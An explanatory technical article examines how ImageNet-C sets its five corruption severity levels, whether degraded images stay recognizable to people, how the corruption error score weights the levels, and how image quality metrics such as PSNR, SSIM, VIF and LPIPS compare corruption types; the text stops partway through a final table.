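# Corruption severity levels and human recognition thresholds in ImageNet-C

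## ImageNet-C, severity levels and recognition thresholds

ImageNet-C is a collection of deliberately degraded photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. The photographs come from ImageNet, which sorts its images into 1,000 object categories and has about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 validation images for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 computer-generated corruptions to the validation images, each at five severity levels from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strongest). This produced 75 conditions and 3.75 million test images.

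| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Obstruction, ice on a lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting and colour, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

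Each corruption type has a parameter that controls its strength, such as the standard deviation of the noise, and each severity level sets that parameter to a fixed value. Some details still vary randomly between images, such as the shape of the fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions and supply four extra types for development (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which is why some papers count 19 types. They describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing" and illustrate this with a frog under five strengths of impulse noise.

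### Label preservation

Every corrupted image keeps the label of the original photograph. This is harmless for the frog at level 1, where a model that answers "lizard" has made a mistake that a person would not make. But if the noise is so heavy that nobody could tell what the picture shows, "lizard" is still scored as an error, and that error reflects the picture more than the model. An error on a corrupted image should count against a model only if the original label can still be determined from that image, a condition called label preservation.

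In *LAION-C*, a later benchmark with more artificial corruptions, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) state the condition for a fair corruption in terms of probabilities. If X is the image and Y its label, a fair corruption changes P(X), the distribution of images, but not P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. Extreme noise also changes P(Y|X), because "frog" is hardly more probable than "bicycle" given a frame of near-pure static.

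A corrupted image can retain information about its label that a model can use but a person can't. Li and colleagues took a large pretrained classifier and trained it further on their own corruptions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in pasted patches, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on images rebuilt out of small tiles. The images therefore contained a good deal of information about the label that the model had not been using. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably extracted it through features no human relies on. For ImageNet-C, human recognition is the natural standard, because Hendrycks and Dietterich justify the benchmark by comparison with human vision.

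Hendrycks and Dietterich give little support for their influential comparison between classifiers and people. They write that people are "not confused by many forms of corruption such as snow, blur, pixelation" and call the classifiers of the day "decidedly subhuman", but they report no test of people on ImageNet-C images. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), reasoned that newer networks were hardly more robust than the older AlexNet and "therefore below human-level", which assumes that the human level is known.

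They do cite human experiments on other images. In one, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), 15 people recruited online sorted pictures of dogs into ten breeds under Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. The people beat three neural networks, even after the networks had trained on the same kinds of distortion. This is decent evidence that human vision was more robust than the networks of 2017, but it doesn't show whether people can still recognize a German shepherd in level 5 fog.

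Later papers differ on this point. *MoireDB* (2025) repeats the assumption that people can still identify images with such corruption with high accuracy. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes level 5 on the grounds that the degradation often obscures the object. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which covers methods that adjust a model while it is in use, follows earlier work in testing only on level 5, so all 750,000 of its test images come from the level where label preservation is most in doubt.

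Some ImageNet labels are doubtful even for uncorrupted images. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* re-examines 3,259 clean ImageNet photographs from earlier human experiments. At least one observer had misclassified 788 of them, and at least 74 of those 788, about 9%, had an ambiguous label. Human accuracy on corrupted images should therefore be compared with human accuracy on the clean originals rather than with 100%.

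### Three meanings of "equally severe"

Whether level 3 fog is as severe as level 3 noise depends on what "severe" means, and the word is used in at least three ways. Two corruptions can be called equally severe if their strengths sit at matching points on their parameter scales, if they reduce a reference classifier's accuracy by the same amount, or if people correctly name the object equally often under both.

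In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, fog adds a pale haze that changes nearly every pixel a lot, but neighbouring pixels change together, so the dog's outline stays in place, only fainter. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, which preserves the broad pattern of light and dark but obscures the fur and fine edges. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured both corruptions on the distributed ImageNet-C files in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. The table gives their average PSNR and SSIM scores at level 3. PSNR is based on pixel-by-pixel differences, while SSIM compares local patterns. For both, a higher value means a picture closer to the original.

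| Measure at level 3 | Fog | Gaussian noise | Harsher by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 12.7 dB | 18.4 dB | Fog |
| SSIM | 0.53 | 0.34 | Noise |
| Accuracy of one classifier (70% on clean images) | 46% | 30% | Noise |

The two image scores rank the pictures differently, and the classifier's accuracy matches the SSIM ranking. At level 1, the classifier is almost as accurate under noise (54%) as under fog (56%). By level 5, its accuracy drops to 28% under fog and 5% under noise. The strongest fog is about as hard for this model as level 3 noise.

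Equal parameter steps cannot make severity levels comparable across corruption types, since the setting for fog and the standard deviation of noise have no common unit. Even a common unit would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues added some corruptions of their own, two of which hide the same share of the picture at each level, rising from 2% to 30%. At 30%, the classifier's accuracy was 38% when the hidden area was scattered spots and 47% when it was a patch mask, which is one large contiguous block. They caution that a given level in their suite does not mean equal difficulty across types.

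Equal harm to a reference model is a better-defined standard, but it depends on which model is used. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images under Gaussian noise and 81.9% under fog, a gap of about 7 points. The figures Hendrycks and Dietterich publish for ResNet-50, a newer network, work out to roughly 71% and 54%, a gap of 17 points. Levels tuned to be equally harmful to AlexNet would therefore not be equally harmful to ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that corruption types differ in difficulty, since fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does. They account for this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's when they compute their score, but they don't adjust the levels themselves.

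Dodge and Karam's results are evidence against using a classifier as a substitute for human observers. In their experiment, human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks showed the opposite trend. People and networks saw the same distorted pictures, so the choice of distortion strengths cannot explain the reversal. Dodge and Karam suggest that recognition under noise depends on the global layout of the picture, and that convolutional networks may rely on texture, which noise destroys. The experiment used only fifteen people and ten dog breeds, but one clear reversal is enough to show that ranking corruptions by their harm to a model need not give the human ranking.

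The human ranking for the dog in fog is still guesswork. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), a much larger human study, had 7,718 participants and covered 14 corruption types, including eight of the 15 main types in ImageNet-C and one of its extra types. It did not test fog, nor did it test snow or pixelation, two of the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich said give people no trouble.

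### Psychometric curves and recognition thresholds

Experimental psychology has a long-established method for measuring how much corruption harms human recognition. Researchers show people pictures at several corruption strengths, ask them to name the object in each, and plot the share of correct answers against strength. The plot, or a smooth function fitted to it, is called a psychometric curve. It starts near 100% for clean pictures and falls towards the guess rate, the accuracy expected from guessing alone. With 16 equally likely answers, the guess rate is 1/16, or about 6%.

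A recognition threshold is the corruption strength at which accuracy falls to a stated level. In an invented example, people name the object correctly in 97% of pictures at a noise strength of 20, 92% at 40, 70% at 60, 30% at 80 and 10% at 100. Accuracy passes 50% halfway between strengths 60 and 80, so the 50% threshold is 70. The 75% threshold from the same data is about 55, so a threshold is hard to interpret unless its accuracy level is given.

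Suppose that ImageNet-C's level 3 noise had a strength of 60, and that people scored 96%, 94%, 90%, 85% and 78% on the five levels of fog. At level 3, people would then be right 70% of the time under noise and 90% under fog. Accuracy under fog would stay above the 50% threshold at all five levels, and even level 5 fog would be easier for people than level 3 noise. Human accuracy makes it possible to compare the two types, even though their strengths cannot be compared directly.

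Robert Geirhos and colleagues have produced such curves for both people and networks. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports the stimulus level at which each observer reaches 50% correct, estimated as above by linear interpolation between the two nearest measurements. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) uses eight strengths for most of its distortions, including uniform noise and contrast reduction from 100% to 1%. The range of strengths matters as much as the number of steps, because a curve that never falls has no threshold. Dodge and Karam found in preliminary trials that people still did well at a noise standard deviation of 100, so they extended the range to 200. Li and colleagues tuned their five levels to take accuracy from near-perfect to chance, with the top level set so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess.

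Recognition thresholds also depend on experimental conditions. Li and colleagues' 19 participants sat in a dark laboratory, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Dodge and Karam's participants worked at their own computers, took about six seconds over a typical clean picture, and could view example photographs of each breed. The same noisy picture of a dog could be recognizable in one experiment but not in the other.

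### The two questions

A reader who concludes from a table of scores that a model handles fog better than noise is assuming that severity levels are comparable across corruption types, so that people can recognize an object equally well at level 3 of each. If the fog levels are milder for people, part of the difference in scores comes from how the levels were set.

Average human accuracy at level 5, the strongest level, does not show how often the object is unrecognizable. An accuracy of 50% could mean that half of the viewers get each picture wrong, or that everyone gets the same half of the pictures wrong and the other half right. Label preservation fails much more clearly in the second case. Distinguishing the two requires several answers per picture. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) reports about 89% human accuracy at level 5, but it used 30 hand-picked video clips of actions with sound, so that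 figure can't be assumed to hold for still photographs of objects.

The share of unreadable images matters more as models improve. Li and colleagues found that average model accuracy on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C stays near or above 60% even as severity rises, partly because training images from the web already include blur, noise and compression. Suppose 5% of the test images are unreadable and a model gets all of them wrong. These images account for a twelfth of the model's errors if it misclassifies 60% of all images, but half if it misclassifies 10%.

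## How the five levels were set and how the score uses them

In the ImageNet-C code, a severity level is a position in a list of five settings. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python package of that code, has a function that takes a 224 × 224 colour image, the name of a corruption type and a whole number for the severity. For Gaussian noise, the code picks the standard deviation like this:

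`c = [0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38][severity - 1]`

Level 3 noise uses the third number in its list, 0.18, and level 3 fog uses the third entry in a separate list. Nothing in the code connects the two lists.

### The parameter values

The values below come from yamle, an open-source library whose developers adapted the corruption code from Hendrycks and Dietterich's own repository.

| Type and parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
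|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation (black = 0, white = 1) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur: radius of the blurring disc, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fog: amount of fog | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog: texture setting (lower = rougher cloud) | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Contrast: share of the contrast kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Pixelation: share of the width kept | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
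| JPEG compression: quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each of a pixel's three colour values and clips any result that falls outside the scale. The standard deviation is about 20 at level 1 and 97 at level 5. At level 5, nearly a fifth of the colour values on a mid-grey surface are clipped to 0 or 255. People in Dodge and Karam's preliminary trials still did well at a standard deviation of 100. Their task was easier in some ways (ten dog breeds, no hurry), so this is only weak evidence that level 5 noise may leave many objects recognizable.

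Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in a disc around it. The disc covers 29 pixels at level 1 and 317 at level 5. At level 5 it is 21 pixels across, almost a tenth of the picture's width. Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, which leaves 134 blocks across at level 1 and 56 at level 5. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail within 8 × 8 pixel squares. In the standard encoder, the rounding is about 3.6 times as coarse at level 5 as at level 1.

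Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards the picture's average colour. At level 5, a picture that used the full range from 0 to 255 spans only about 13 steps. Fog also weakens the original picture, because the code adds a random cloud and then scales the sum back into range. If the picture contains pure white, that scaling divides the original contrast by 1 plus the amount of fog. This puts fog and contrast reduction, unusually for two corruption types, on a common scale:

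| Original contrast that remains | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduction | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Fog | 40% | 33% | 29% | 29% | 25% |

The two types start out equal, but by level 5 fog leaves five times as much of the original contrast, so the two lists clearly don't reduce contrast at the same rate. Fog isn't necessarily easier for people, though, because the cloud adds shapes that compete with the object.

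The steps within a list follow no common rule either. Gaussian noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 each time, while brightness goes up by equal amounts (0.1 to 0.5). Contrast drops by a quarter at the first step and by half at each of the last two. The amount of fog is the same at levels 3 and 4, where only the texture setting changes, making the fog rougher. In elastic transformation, levels 1 and 2 stretch and tilt the picture on a large scale, moving reference points by up to a fifth of its width at level 2. From level 3 on, that limit is a fiftieth of the width, and the distortion is mostly a fine ripple of a pixel or two, so level 3 is a different kind of distortion from level 2 rather than a stronger version. Plots of human accuracy on these images should therefore have the parameter on the horizontal axis where there is a single one, since the distance between two level numbers has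 no fixed meaning.

Neither version of the paper gives a reason for these particular values. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that they use several levels because corruptions occur at varying intensities. They illustrate the range with a single picture in each version, a fish under pixelation in 2018 and a frog under impulse noise in 2019. They may have judged the strengths by eye, but this is a guess. They did not tune the values to make every corruption type equally hard for AlexNet, since its error, averaged over the five levels, ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise.

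### Reproducing a level exactly

A parameter measured in pixels is meaningful only for a given image size. If a researcher blurs a 448-pixel picture with a disc of radius 10 and then halves the picture, the result looks like a blur of radius 5 at the standard size, which is between levels 2 and 3. TensorFlow distributes a re-creation of ImageNet-C, and its developers had to correct the order of cropping and resizing, as well as the file encoding, in a later version.

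The official files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. For consistency, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that researchers use these files rather than recompute the corruptions (Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces their README). Using them also makes sense for human experiments, since otherwise people and models may see slightly different pictures. The yamle code is convenient for looking up parameter values but can't regenerate the whole dataset. Its fog function accepts only image widths that are powers of two, which rules out 224 pixels, and its frost function stops with an error on anything larger than 64 pixels.

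### Smaller images have different lists

Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide CIFAR-10-C, with 32 × 32 images in ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet-C, with 64 × 64 images in 200 categories. Both have five levels, numbered 1 to 5, but the parameter values differ. The table gives the values at levels 1 and 5.

| Parameter, level 1 → level 5 | ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
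| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.08 → 0.38 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.04 → 0.10 |
| Defocus blur, radius in pixels | 3 → 10 | 0.5 → 3 | 0.3 → 1.5 |
| Fog, amount | 1.5 → 3 | 0.4 → 2 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
| Contrast kept | 0.4 → 0.05 | 0.4 → 0.05 | 0.75 → 0.15 |
| Pixelation, width kept | 0.6 → 0.25 | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.95 → 0.65 |
| JPEG quality | 25 → 7 | 65 → 25 | 80 → 40 |

CIFAR-10-C uses much milder settings than ImageNet-C: its strongest JPEG compression, at quality 40, is gentler than ImageNet-C's mildest. But its images are smaller and have less detail to lose. Level 5 pixelation leaves 20 blocks across a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 56 across an ImageNet one. The level 5 defocus disc is 3 pixels wide in CIFAR-10-C and 21 in ImageNet-C, which is the same share of the image width.

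For noise, the ranking may even reverse. Averaging over n pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of √n. A given part of the picture, such as a dog's head, has 49 times as many pixels in an image 224 pixels wide as in one 32 pixels wide, so averaging over it reduces noise by a factor 7 times as large. By this rough measure, a standard deviation of 0.10 in the small image corresponds to 0.70 in the large one, well above the 0.38 that ImageNet-C uses at level 5.

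Corruptions can also work differently on small images. At levels 1 to 3 of CIFAR-10-C, the defocus disc has a radius of half a pixel or less, so it covers a single pixel, and all the blurring comes from a second setting that softens the disc's edge. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2018 that results on 32 × 32 images are "not predictive of corruption robustness on larger images". They were writing about models, but a human recognition threshold measured on CIFAR-10-C shouldn't be applied to ImageNet-C either.

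### The corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the five levels into a score called the corruption error, or CE. For one model and one corruption type:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's error rates on the same images. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruption types being harder than others, as fog is harder than brightness. The average of the 15 CE values is the mean corruption error, or mCE, which is the main number in most comparisons. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%.

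An invented example shows how the levels enter the score.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 360 |
| Model's error (%) | 30 | 40 | 55 | 75 | 90 | 290 |
| Share of the model's total error | 10% | 14% | 19% | 26% | 31% | 100% |

The CE is 290/360, or 80.6%. Level 5 supplies 31% of the model's total error and level 1 supplies 10%, so the images with the most doubtful labels contribute about three times as much as the mildest ones. Dividing by AlexNet's sum doesn't change these shares, because it scales all five levels by the same number. If the formula instead divided the errors level by level and averaged the five ratios, the score would be 77.6% and level 5's share would fall to 24%. That formula still wouldn't change the levels themselves, and AlexNet's errors don't measure how large the step from level 3 to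 level 4 is for a person.

The division doesn't correct for images that people can't recognize either. Suppose people can't recognize 60% of the level 5 images in this example but can recognize all the others. A model that misclassifies exactly those images has errors of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60, so its CE is 60/360, or about 17%.

Real CE values are easy to misread in another way. Multiplying ResNet-50's CE by AlexNet's average error recovers ResNet-50's own average error:

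| Type | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% |

ResNet-50's CE is 57% for brightness and 89% for glass blur, which means it makes 57% and 89% as many errors as AlexNet on those corruptions. CE measures improvement over AlexNet, so a hard corruption can have a low CE. For example, ResNet-50 makes more errors under fog than under JPEG compression, but its CE is higher for JPEG compression because AlexNet handled compressed images comparatively well.

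AlexNet's errors are also a poor measure of the difficulty that a corruption adds. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, so only 13 points of its 56.5% error on brightened images come from the brightening. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a second score, the relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error at every level before dividing. ResNet-50 then gets 62% for brightness and 126% for glass blur. Glass blur lowers ResNet-50's accuracy more than AlexNet's, although ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors overall. The relative score separates robustness from ordinary accuracy better than the CE does, but it also doesn't account for the spacing of the levels or what people can see.

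They also say that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is a plain average of error rates. This is right for a single corruption type, because dividing every model's errors by the same number can't change their order, but wrong for the average over types, because the baseline determines how much each type counts. With AlexNet as the baseline, one point of error on brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise (92.3/56.5). This can change which model ranks first. One hypothetical model might have errors of 30% on brightness and 80% on impulse noise, and another 40% and 68%. The second model has the lower plain average over these two types, 54% to 55%, but the first has the lower average after division by AlexNet's errors, 70% to 72%.

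### Setting strength by a reference model's error

The corruption error uses a reference model after the images are made. A benchmark's designers can also use one before making the images, to choose the corruption strengths, instead of matching corruption types by PSNR, SSIM or human accuracy. Two later suites built on ImageNet-C do this in quite different ways.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether training methods that do well on ImageNet-C also help against unfamiliar corruptions. To find out, they built ImageNet-C-bar (usually written with a bar over the C), a suite meant to differ from ImageNet-C without being harder. They started with 30 new corruption types at ten strengths each, keeping the images "human interpretable". For each type, they chose groups of five strengths across which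 a baseline model's errors spread roughly as they do in ImageNet-C. They assembled candidate suites of ten types whose average error was within 1% of ImageNet-C's, and picked the types least similar to ImageNet-C, as measured with a classifier. Mintun and colleagues point out that without the fixed average, this search would probably have picked the hardest corruptions at the highest strengths.

The two suites are closely matched overall. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. Training with Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to the training images, lowers the error to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on ImageNet-C-bar. Given the similar starting errors, this is good evidence that most of the gain doesn't carry over to unfamiliar corruptions.

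The same baseline model's error on individual corruption types ranges from 32.4% for sparkles to 84.7% for concentric sine waves, so matching the average doesn't show whether level 3 of one type is as hard as level 3 of another.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, needed much tighter control. They were testing models that keep adjusting themselves while in use, over runs of 7.5 million images. If difficulty jumps whenever the corruption type changes, as it does when researchers string together the level 5 images of ImageNet-C, it is hard to tell a failing method from a hard stretch of images. Their suite is called Continuously Changing Corruptions, or CCC, and they built it in three steps:

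1. They interpolated ImageNet-C's parameters to get strengths from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and applied two corruption types to each image, one after the other.
2. They measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of two types and two strengths, which took more than 463 million corrupted images.
3. They chose a target accuracy of 34%, 17% or 2% and moved gradually from one type to the next. At each step they either weakened the outgoing corruption or strengthened the incoming one by 0.25, whichever kept ResNet-50 closest to the target.

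Here the calibration applies to each combination of types, so the objection to ImageNet-C-bar does not hold. A stretch of fog mixed with noise is about as hard for ResNet-50 as a stretch of blur mixed with frost. The middle target is close to ResNet-50's 18% average accuracy on the level 5 images of ImageNet-C.

Such a calibration carries over to other models fairly well at the level of a whole suite. Mintun and colleagues compared five models that don't depend mainly on special training images, and each model's average errors on the two suites differ by at most 3.4 points. Press and colleagues report that a vision transformer, a different kind of network, also has stable accuracy over the course of a CCC run. They needed the calibration to carry over only in this sense.

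The target accuracies don't carry over to the vision transformer, which scores 42% on the 17% setting and 22% on the 2% setting, where ResNet-50 scores 1.5%. ResNet-50's near-total failure on those images therefore doesn't show that the objects have disappeared from them. Press and colleagues call AlexNet "less pertinent in present-day contexts", and the same is now true of ResNet-50, which dates from 2016.

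Calibration by corruption type also becomes outdated, because models don't improve equally on every corruption. AlexNet's average errors on fog, defocus blur and glass blur are within one point of each other, but ResNet-50's span about 20 points.

Recalibrating to a current model would restore the match for a while, but old and new scores would no longer be comparable. It would also raise the strengths, because holding a better model at 17% accuracy requires heavier corruption. CCC sets its strengths by ResNet-50's accuracy alone, which doesn't show when the images become too corrupted for people to recognize the object. Mintun and colleagues did make human interpretability a condition, but they don't say how they checked it.

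## Comparing corruption types with image quality metrics

Corruption strengths matched using one classifier's errors no longer match when classifiers improve. An image quality metric, a formula that scores how far a degraded picture departs from its original, mostly avoids this problem. It is also the easiest way to check a severity scale, because it needs no observers. If level 3 of two corruption types had the same score, this would be evidence that they are equally severe only to the extent that the score tracks what people can recognize.

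### PSNR and SSIM

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one picture from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. For pixel values from 0 to 255:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a drop of 10 dB means the mean squared error (MSE) is ten times larger. An MSE of 210 gives 24.9 dB, and an MSE of 2,500 gives 14.2 dB. PSNR does not depend on how the errors are arranged in the image, so a uniform haze and a layer of static can have the same score.

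Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM, the structural similarity index, to take arrangement into account. It moves a small window, 11 pixels across, over both pictures and multiplies three terms at each position:

- brightness = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)
- contrast = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)
- structure = (σₓᵧ + C₂/2) / (σₓσᵧ + C₂/2)

Here μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two pictures. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the terms stable in flat areas. The structure term is essentially a correlation, so it stays near 1 if the pattern of light and dark remains, even if it is much fainter. The SSIM of the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

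Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210. SSIM was 0.99 after a brightness shift, 0.92 after a contrast stretch, 0.77 with salt-and-pepper noise, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after JPEG compression. They also took a noisy crop with an MSE of 2,500 and searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at that MSE, which were 0.93 and −0.54. PSNR is calculated from MSE, so PSNR alone is a poor predictor of SSIM.

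### VIF and LPIPS

VIF, or visual information fidelity, treats damage as lost information. Sheikh and Bovik (2006), in *Image Information and Visual Quality*, compute it in four steps:

1. Split both pictures into bands of finer and coarser detail.
2. In each small neighbourhood, estimate what share of the original pattern remains (the gain, g) and how much unrelated noise the corruption added (its variance, v).
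3. Add a fixed noise variance, n, to both pictures to represent the limits of human vision.
4. Estimate how much information about the original an observer could extract from each picture, and divide the figure for the degraded picture by the figure for the original.

For a single piece of detail with variance s, this comes to:

VIF = log₂(1 + g²s / (v + n)) / log₂(1 + s / n)

The full metric sums the top and the bottom over all neighbourhoods and bands before dividing. If s is 15 and n is 1, the bottom is log₂ 16, or 4. Added noise with a variance of 4 reduces the top to log₂ 4, or 2, so VIF is 0.5. Cutting the contrast to 45% without adding noise also gives a VIF of about 0.5. VIF is useful for comparing corruption types because it measures the effects of noise and faded contrast on the same scale.

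VIF is 1 for an undamaged picture and can exceed 1 if a change increases contrast. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure of damage called visual change as 1 − VIF. Visual change is zero if VIF is above 1 or if a second metric rates the change as invisible.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), described by Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compares the internal responses of a neural network such as AlexNet to two pictures at several layers. At each position, it rescales the responses to a common length, subtracts one set from the other, weights each channel and squares the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers, so a higher value means a bigger difference. In the basic version, human judgments determine only the channel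 weights, and the network is unchanged.

LPIPS brings back some of the dependence on a model that the other three metrics avoid. If AlexNet's responses define the distance, corruptions matched by LPIPS are partly matched by their effect on AlexNet. It's also unclear which network to choose. Zhang, Isola and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification tended to agree better with people (a correlation of 0.64). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which this relationship can be negative.

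### The human data behind the metrics

PSNR is a plain error measure designed without human data. The other three metrics are supported by human data, but for a task other than object recognition.

| Metric | Pictures in the original study | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs | Quality, from "Bad" to "Excellent" |
| VIF | 779 degraded versions of 29 photographs | How visible and annoying the damage was |
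| LPIPS | Distorted patches, 64 × 64 pixels | Which of two patches was closer to the original, or whether two patches were the same |

Participants in these studies did not have to name objects. Zhang, Isola and colleagues chose small patches partly to reduce the influence of meaning on responses. This suited a study of visual similarity, but it makes their 484,000 judgments weak evidence about whether people can still recognize an object.

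Image quality is an imperfect guide to recognizability. Heavy JPEG compression can make a close-up of a dog ugly while leaving it clearly recognizable as a dog. A black patch over a small bird in a large landscape hides the bird but leaves most of the picture unchanged. All four metrics average over the whole picture without accounting for which part contains the labeled object.

The metrics also predict quality less well across corruption types than within them. Sheikh and Bovik tested PSNR, SSIM and VIF on five kinds of damage: JPEG, JPEG2000, white noise, Gaussian blur and transmission errors. Across all five, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.83 for PSNR, 0.91 for SSIM and 0.95 for VIF. These correlations are high and VIF's advantage is real, but when ratings were plotted against scores separately for each kind of damage, the curves spread apart at the poor end of the scale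 for every metric. Sheikh and Bovik suggest that people may lack a steady standard for judging very bad pictures. Different groups of people also rated each kind of damage, so a comparison across types assumes that the groups used the scale in the same way. The higher ImageNet-C levels lie at the poor end of the scale, where the metrics have the least support.

### Calibrating new corruptions to a corridor

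Zhang, Prasse and colleagues' 2026 suite combines four ImageNet-C corruption types with six new ones that imitate sensor faults, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. The new types had no existing severity levels, so the team set them using PSNR and SSIM before testing any model. For each type and level, they averaged both metrics over 500 images spread across the categories. They required the damage to increase at every level and to stay within a range based on ImageNet-C, which ran from a PSNR of about 25 dB with high SSIM at level 1 to 12–14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at level 5.

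ImageNet-C itself doesn't fit that corridor. These are the level 5 averages for its four types, with accuracy for the same classifier as in the earlier comparison of fog and noise (70% on clean images):

| Level 5 | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 18.0 dB | 0.47 | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 dB | 0.17 | 5% |
| JPEG compression | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 24% |
| Fog | 12.2 dB | 0.47 | 28% |

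None of the four falls within both level 5 ranges. By PSNR, the strongest JPEG compression belongs at level 1 of the corridor, while the mildest fog, at 14.4 dB, is close to level 5. Of the six new types, only random pixel dropout and row/column dropout fall within both ranges. Patch masking misses the SSIM range by a wide margin (0.67) because it leaves most windows in the image untouched. Meeting both ranges is hard because the two metrics respond so differently to each kind of damage.

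Zhang, Prasse and colleagues treat levels as comparable only within a type, because their new corruptions are often harsher at level 5 than the ImageNet-C ones. The new types also score worse on the image quality metrics, averaging 12.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.39, against 17.1 dB and 0.46 for the four older types. But the classifier was more accurate on the new types, averaging 33% against 18% on the older ones.

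The same problem appears if all ten types are ranked at level 5. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The rank correlation between PSNR and the classifier's accuracy is about −0.5, so the types that are mild by PSNR tend to be the ones on which the classifier is less accurate. For SSIM, the correlation is about +0.5. With only ten types, neither figure is reliably different from zero, but neither metric looks suitable for equating severity across types.

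### Fog, JPEG compression and motion blur

Two comparisons from the same data show how a metric can mislead. The second classifier in the table scores 75.5% on clean images.

| Condition | PSNR | SSIM | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, level 1 | 14.4 dB | 0.64 | 56% | 64% |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 24% | 34% |
| Fog, level 5 | 12.2 dB | 0.47 | 28% | 36% |
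| Motion blur, level 5 | 18.0 dB | 0.47 | 14% | 20% |

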